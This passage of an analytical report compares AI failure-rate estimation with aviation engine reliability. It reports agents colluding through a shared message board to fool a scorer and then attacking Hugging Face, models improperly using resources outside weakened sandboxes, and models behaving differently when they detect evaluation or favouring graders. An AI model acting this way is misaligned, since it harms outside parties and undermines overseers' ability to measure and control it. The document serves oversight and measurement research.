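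Reviewers can estimate how many failures a monitor misses by reading a random sample of the sessions it cleared. If it has cleared 10 million sessions and they read 3,000 without finding a failure, the failure rate by the 3/T rule could still be as high as one per 1,000 cleared sessions, or 10,000 failures in all. Lowering that bound to 100 failures would require reading 300,000 sessions without finding one. At ten minutes each, that is 50,000 hours of reading, or a year's work for about 28 people.

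A large developer can afford that for one model, though perhaps not for every version. It would need fewer hours if reviewers concentrated on sessions the monitor rated slightly suspicious, provided those sessions include the failures it missed. Reading more sessions does not help with failures that a careful person would also miss.

### A new model every two months

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with at least GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in between, or about one new model every two months. Development inside the companies is no slower. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. By contrast, Rolls-Royce's Trent 1000 engine has been in service since 2011.

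A short service life matters little for common failures. A model that handles a billion queries a day handles 60 billion in two months. If the developer checks one query in 1,000 with a method that catches half of failures, finding none still shows, at 95% confidence, that the model fails less than once in 10 million queries. A new engine type takes years to accumulate a comparable record.

Finding out why a failure happened takes longer. METR published the Hugging Face investigation more than six weeks after the attack, even though its scope was narrow. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, could take weeks or months. By then the developer may have replaced the model.

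Failure rates can also change greatly from one version to the next. In November 2026 Anthropic published Siren, a test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes (isolated computing environments). According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 improperly used resources outside the permitted environment in 25.8% of scenarios. Mythos 5.1 did so in 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%.

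The models ran without the safeguards of the released products, and the figures do not estimate how often this happens in everyday use. The fall is good news, but a sixteenfold change within one family of models means that an old version's record is a poor guide to a new version, and the next large change could be for the worse.

One answer is to count the old record at a discount that the developer states in advance. Suppose the old version has completed T sessions without a failure, and the new version's failure rate is at most k times the old one's. If the new version has also completed n clean sessions, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is

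λ ≤ 3 ÷ (n + T ÷ k)

Each old session therefore counts as 1/k of a new one. The table assumes that the old version has 100 million clean sessions, that monitoring catches every failure, and that the developer wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 10 million.

| Largest increase the developer allows for | What the old sessions are worth | Clean sessions the new version still needs |
|---|---|---|
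| None | 100 million | None |
| 5 times | 20 million | 10 million |
| 20 times | 5 million | 25 million |
| 100 times | 1 million | 29 million |

In OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4, support for extremism became about five times as common, so a fivefold allowance for change between versions looks like a minimum. Frequent releases help, because each one gives the developer another measurement of how far rates move, while an engine maker sees few such changes in a decade. The discount should apply only to sessions without failures. A failure in the old version is evidence that the failure is possible, and it should count in full until someone shows that the new version has corrected it.

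### Tasks that nobody had tried before

An airliner's engine does much the same work on every flight, but developers keep giving AI models longer tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI found that a model trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that pre-deployment tests had missed these failures and that the company paused access to the model. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted.

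A record of a billion short conversations would have been weak evidence about that model. Past records are also weak evidence when customers change the instructions. In the Siren tests, stating the rules of the environment explicitly reduced attempts to get past them, so a failure rate measured among customers who write careful instructions may be too low for those who don't.

Developers can partly address this by publishing separate rates for different kinds of use, such as chat, short coding tasks and day-long tasks. Each rate is then based on fewer sessions. This matters less for a developer with millions of users than for an airline with ten aircraft, but the newest and riskiest uses will always have the shortest record.

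### Agents that fail together

The Hugging Face incident is the clearest case against treating each agent as a separate trial. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running several different models, and intended each to work alone. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared software service, often about how to fool the scorer. About 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the scorer worked.

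The 700 are a share of the agents that used the message board, not of all the agents OpenAI launched. Among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but gave helping the group as a reason to take part. An agent that never came across the board would not have had that reason.

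Suppose there were 30,000 agents. An analyst who treated the 700 failures as independent would calculate a failure rate of 2.3%, with a 95% range of about 2.2% to 2.5%. But one message board led to all 700, so they are closer to a single event. The 95% range for the expected number of such events in another such set of tests would then be 0.025 to 5.6, more than a two-hundredfold spread.

Dependence also weakens a clean record. If n agents work in groups of m, survey statisticians would estimate their effective number as

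n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ measures how strongly outcomes within a group are correlated, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if all the agents in a group succeed or fail together. A million clean tasks done in groups of 1,000 are equivalent to about 91,000 independent tasks if ρ is 0.01, about 9,900 if ρ is 0.1, and only 1,000, one for each group, if ρ is 1. The developer cannot estimate ρ from a clean record, because groups in which nothing went wrong look the same whatever its value.

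Ordinary chatbot use is less exposed to this problem. Different users' conversations with the same model are usually unrelated, and their questions vary enough to be a reasonable sample of what users ask. But all copies of the model share the same weaknesses, so when a working attack spreads online, many conversations can fail in the same week.

For agents that share a workplace, the developer can count groups instead of agents. It could also follow the FAA's rule and treat a set of failures as one failure unless it can show they are independent. The incident shows that this standard is demanding, because OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart.

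### Warnings before the attack

Regulators can estimate the chance of losing both engines because losing one is a common, visible step towards it. The attack on Hugging Face also had precursors. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and a model first gained administrator access to the shared service on 26 June, about two weeks before the attack. Wijk and colleagues report both claims but did not check them, and neither shows whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed these events at the time.

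A developer that counted such events, and the agent-hours over which they occurred, could have recognized the danger before an outside company was harmed. This early warning is the strongest reason to measure precursors. A developer can act on it without estimating the rate of the disaster itself, just as EASA restricted the A320neo before it had a reliable shutdown rate.

Estimating a probability from precursors is much harder. The engine formula multiplies two rates over a known diversion time, but nobody has worked out what fraction of unsanctioned message boards lead to an attack, or what fraction of attacks would lead to something worse. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. Boeing had the same difficulty after bearing rings on the MD-11 failed without causing harm.

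Experiments can supply some of the missing numbers. In Siren, Anthropic counted attempts to reach outside resources separately from improper use of them. A developer could do this for each step that leads to serious harm and multiply the results, as TARAM does. The calculation would still omit any path to serious harm that nobody had thought to test.

### When a model's reasoning mentions a test

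Models sometimes behave differently when they appear to be under test, which makes predictions made before release less reliable. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, examined this with OpenAI in September 2025. During one experimental training run, the share of tests in which the model mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%.

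Apollo Research's later *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's joint work with OpenAI has shown that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. It adds that as reinforcement learning (training by reward) progresses, models can increasingly favour the preferences of the grader, which assigns the reward, over what the user or OpenAI's leadership asked for.

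The size of the resulting error depends on how often the model recognises a test. If it recognises a share s of tests and never misbehaves in those, the measured failure rate is (1 − s) times the true rate. With s at 20.6%, the true rate is 1.26 times the measured one, a smaller error than most of the uncertainties in OpenAI's forecasts. With s at 90%, the true rate is ten times the measured one. Estimates of s from written reasoning miss any suspicions that the model doesn't write down. Tests that offer an obvious temptation may also be the easiest to recognise, so the average s could be low even if the tests for the worst behaviour were nearly useless.

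Tests can also overstate the problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an evaluation, and their reasoning was largely about how to pass it. Most would not have had that motive if a customer had given them an achievable task. Replays of real conversations lack many of the clues that reveal a test, which is one reason to prefer them for forecasts.

In real use, however, a model that mistakes a customer's request for a test and behaves well has still given the customer good service, and the record is accurate. The record would mislead if the model behaved better only where it detected monitoring, or if later versions mistook fewer real requests for tests. Apollo's figures come from tests, so they don't show whether either happens in deployment.

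### What outsiders may see

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee-like access". Anthropic acted first, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving a METR team such access and that METR would publish its results. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions.

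OpenAI announced four pilot assessments on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Developer | Outside group | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments by six embedded staff | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
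| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Four months on whether models covertly work against their developers | Substantive conversations only with approved employees, unless OpenAI is involved |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |
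| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi objects that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

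Outside reviewers with access to non-public data can still reach findings that the developer did not. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, used such data to assess part of Anthropic's August report. It agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

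About two weeks earlier, METR had published a review written under tighter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Redactions did limit another METR study, published in November, of how fast Anthropic's AI development is accelerating. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote of that study, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check.

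None of these arrangements gives an outsider what the FAA gets every month for ETOPS engines. METR cannot see Anthropic's customer data, and the published terms of the OpenAI arrangements mention training and test data, monitoring systems and internal use, but not customers' conversations. Apollo's work comes closest because it examines, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert controls during OpenAI's own use. An assessor who reviews tests and internal incidents can judge whether a forecast was careful, but not whether it proved accurate in public use.

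Privacy is a good reason to keep outsiders from reading customers' conversations, and airlines don't have this problem when they report an engine shutdown. But an assessor could run its own grader inside the developer's systems and take out only the totals. It could also plant sessions that contain known failures and check how many the developer counts, without reading any real conversations.

Reported incidents are also hard to interpret without knowing total use. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Even if that is correct, 80 could be a high or a low number, depending on how many agent-hours produced those incidents and which events the state counted.

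### What would settle the dispute

Both sides could test their views on the next few models. Before each release, the developer would publish the failure rate it expects for each severity and kind of use, with a range. It would count failures by the same rule across versions. If it had to improve the monitor, it would run the old and new monitors on the same sessions for a while, so that readers could tell a change in the model from a change in the counting. An outside group would then check the observed rate.

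For example, OpenAI's simulated forecast for GPT-6 Astra of 63 serious flags per 100,000 tasks implies 630 flags in a million tasks. If the forecast were right, the count would usually fall between about 580 and 680, so a count of 1,000 would show that it was wrong. If the outside group planted 300 failures and the monitor caught 240, the catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% range of roughly 75% to 84%. If the monitor catches real failures as often as planted ones, and reviewers confirm every flag, 630 flags would mean about 790 failures.

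If forecasts stayed within about a factor of two over several releases, and an outsider confirmed the counts, it would be hard to argue that models change too quickly for a record to be informative. If the forecasts missed by a factor of ten in unpredictable directions, each new model would have to start with an empty record. OpenAI already publishes forecasts, but its counting rule has changed between system cards, and the published terms of its outside assessments do not include a recount of failures in customers' use.
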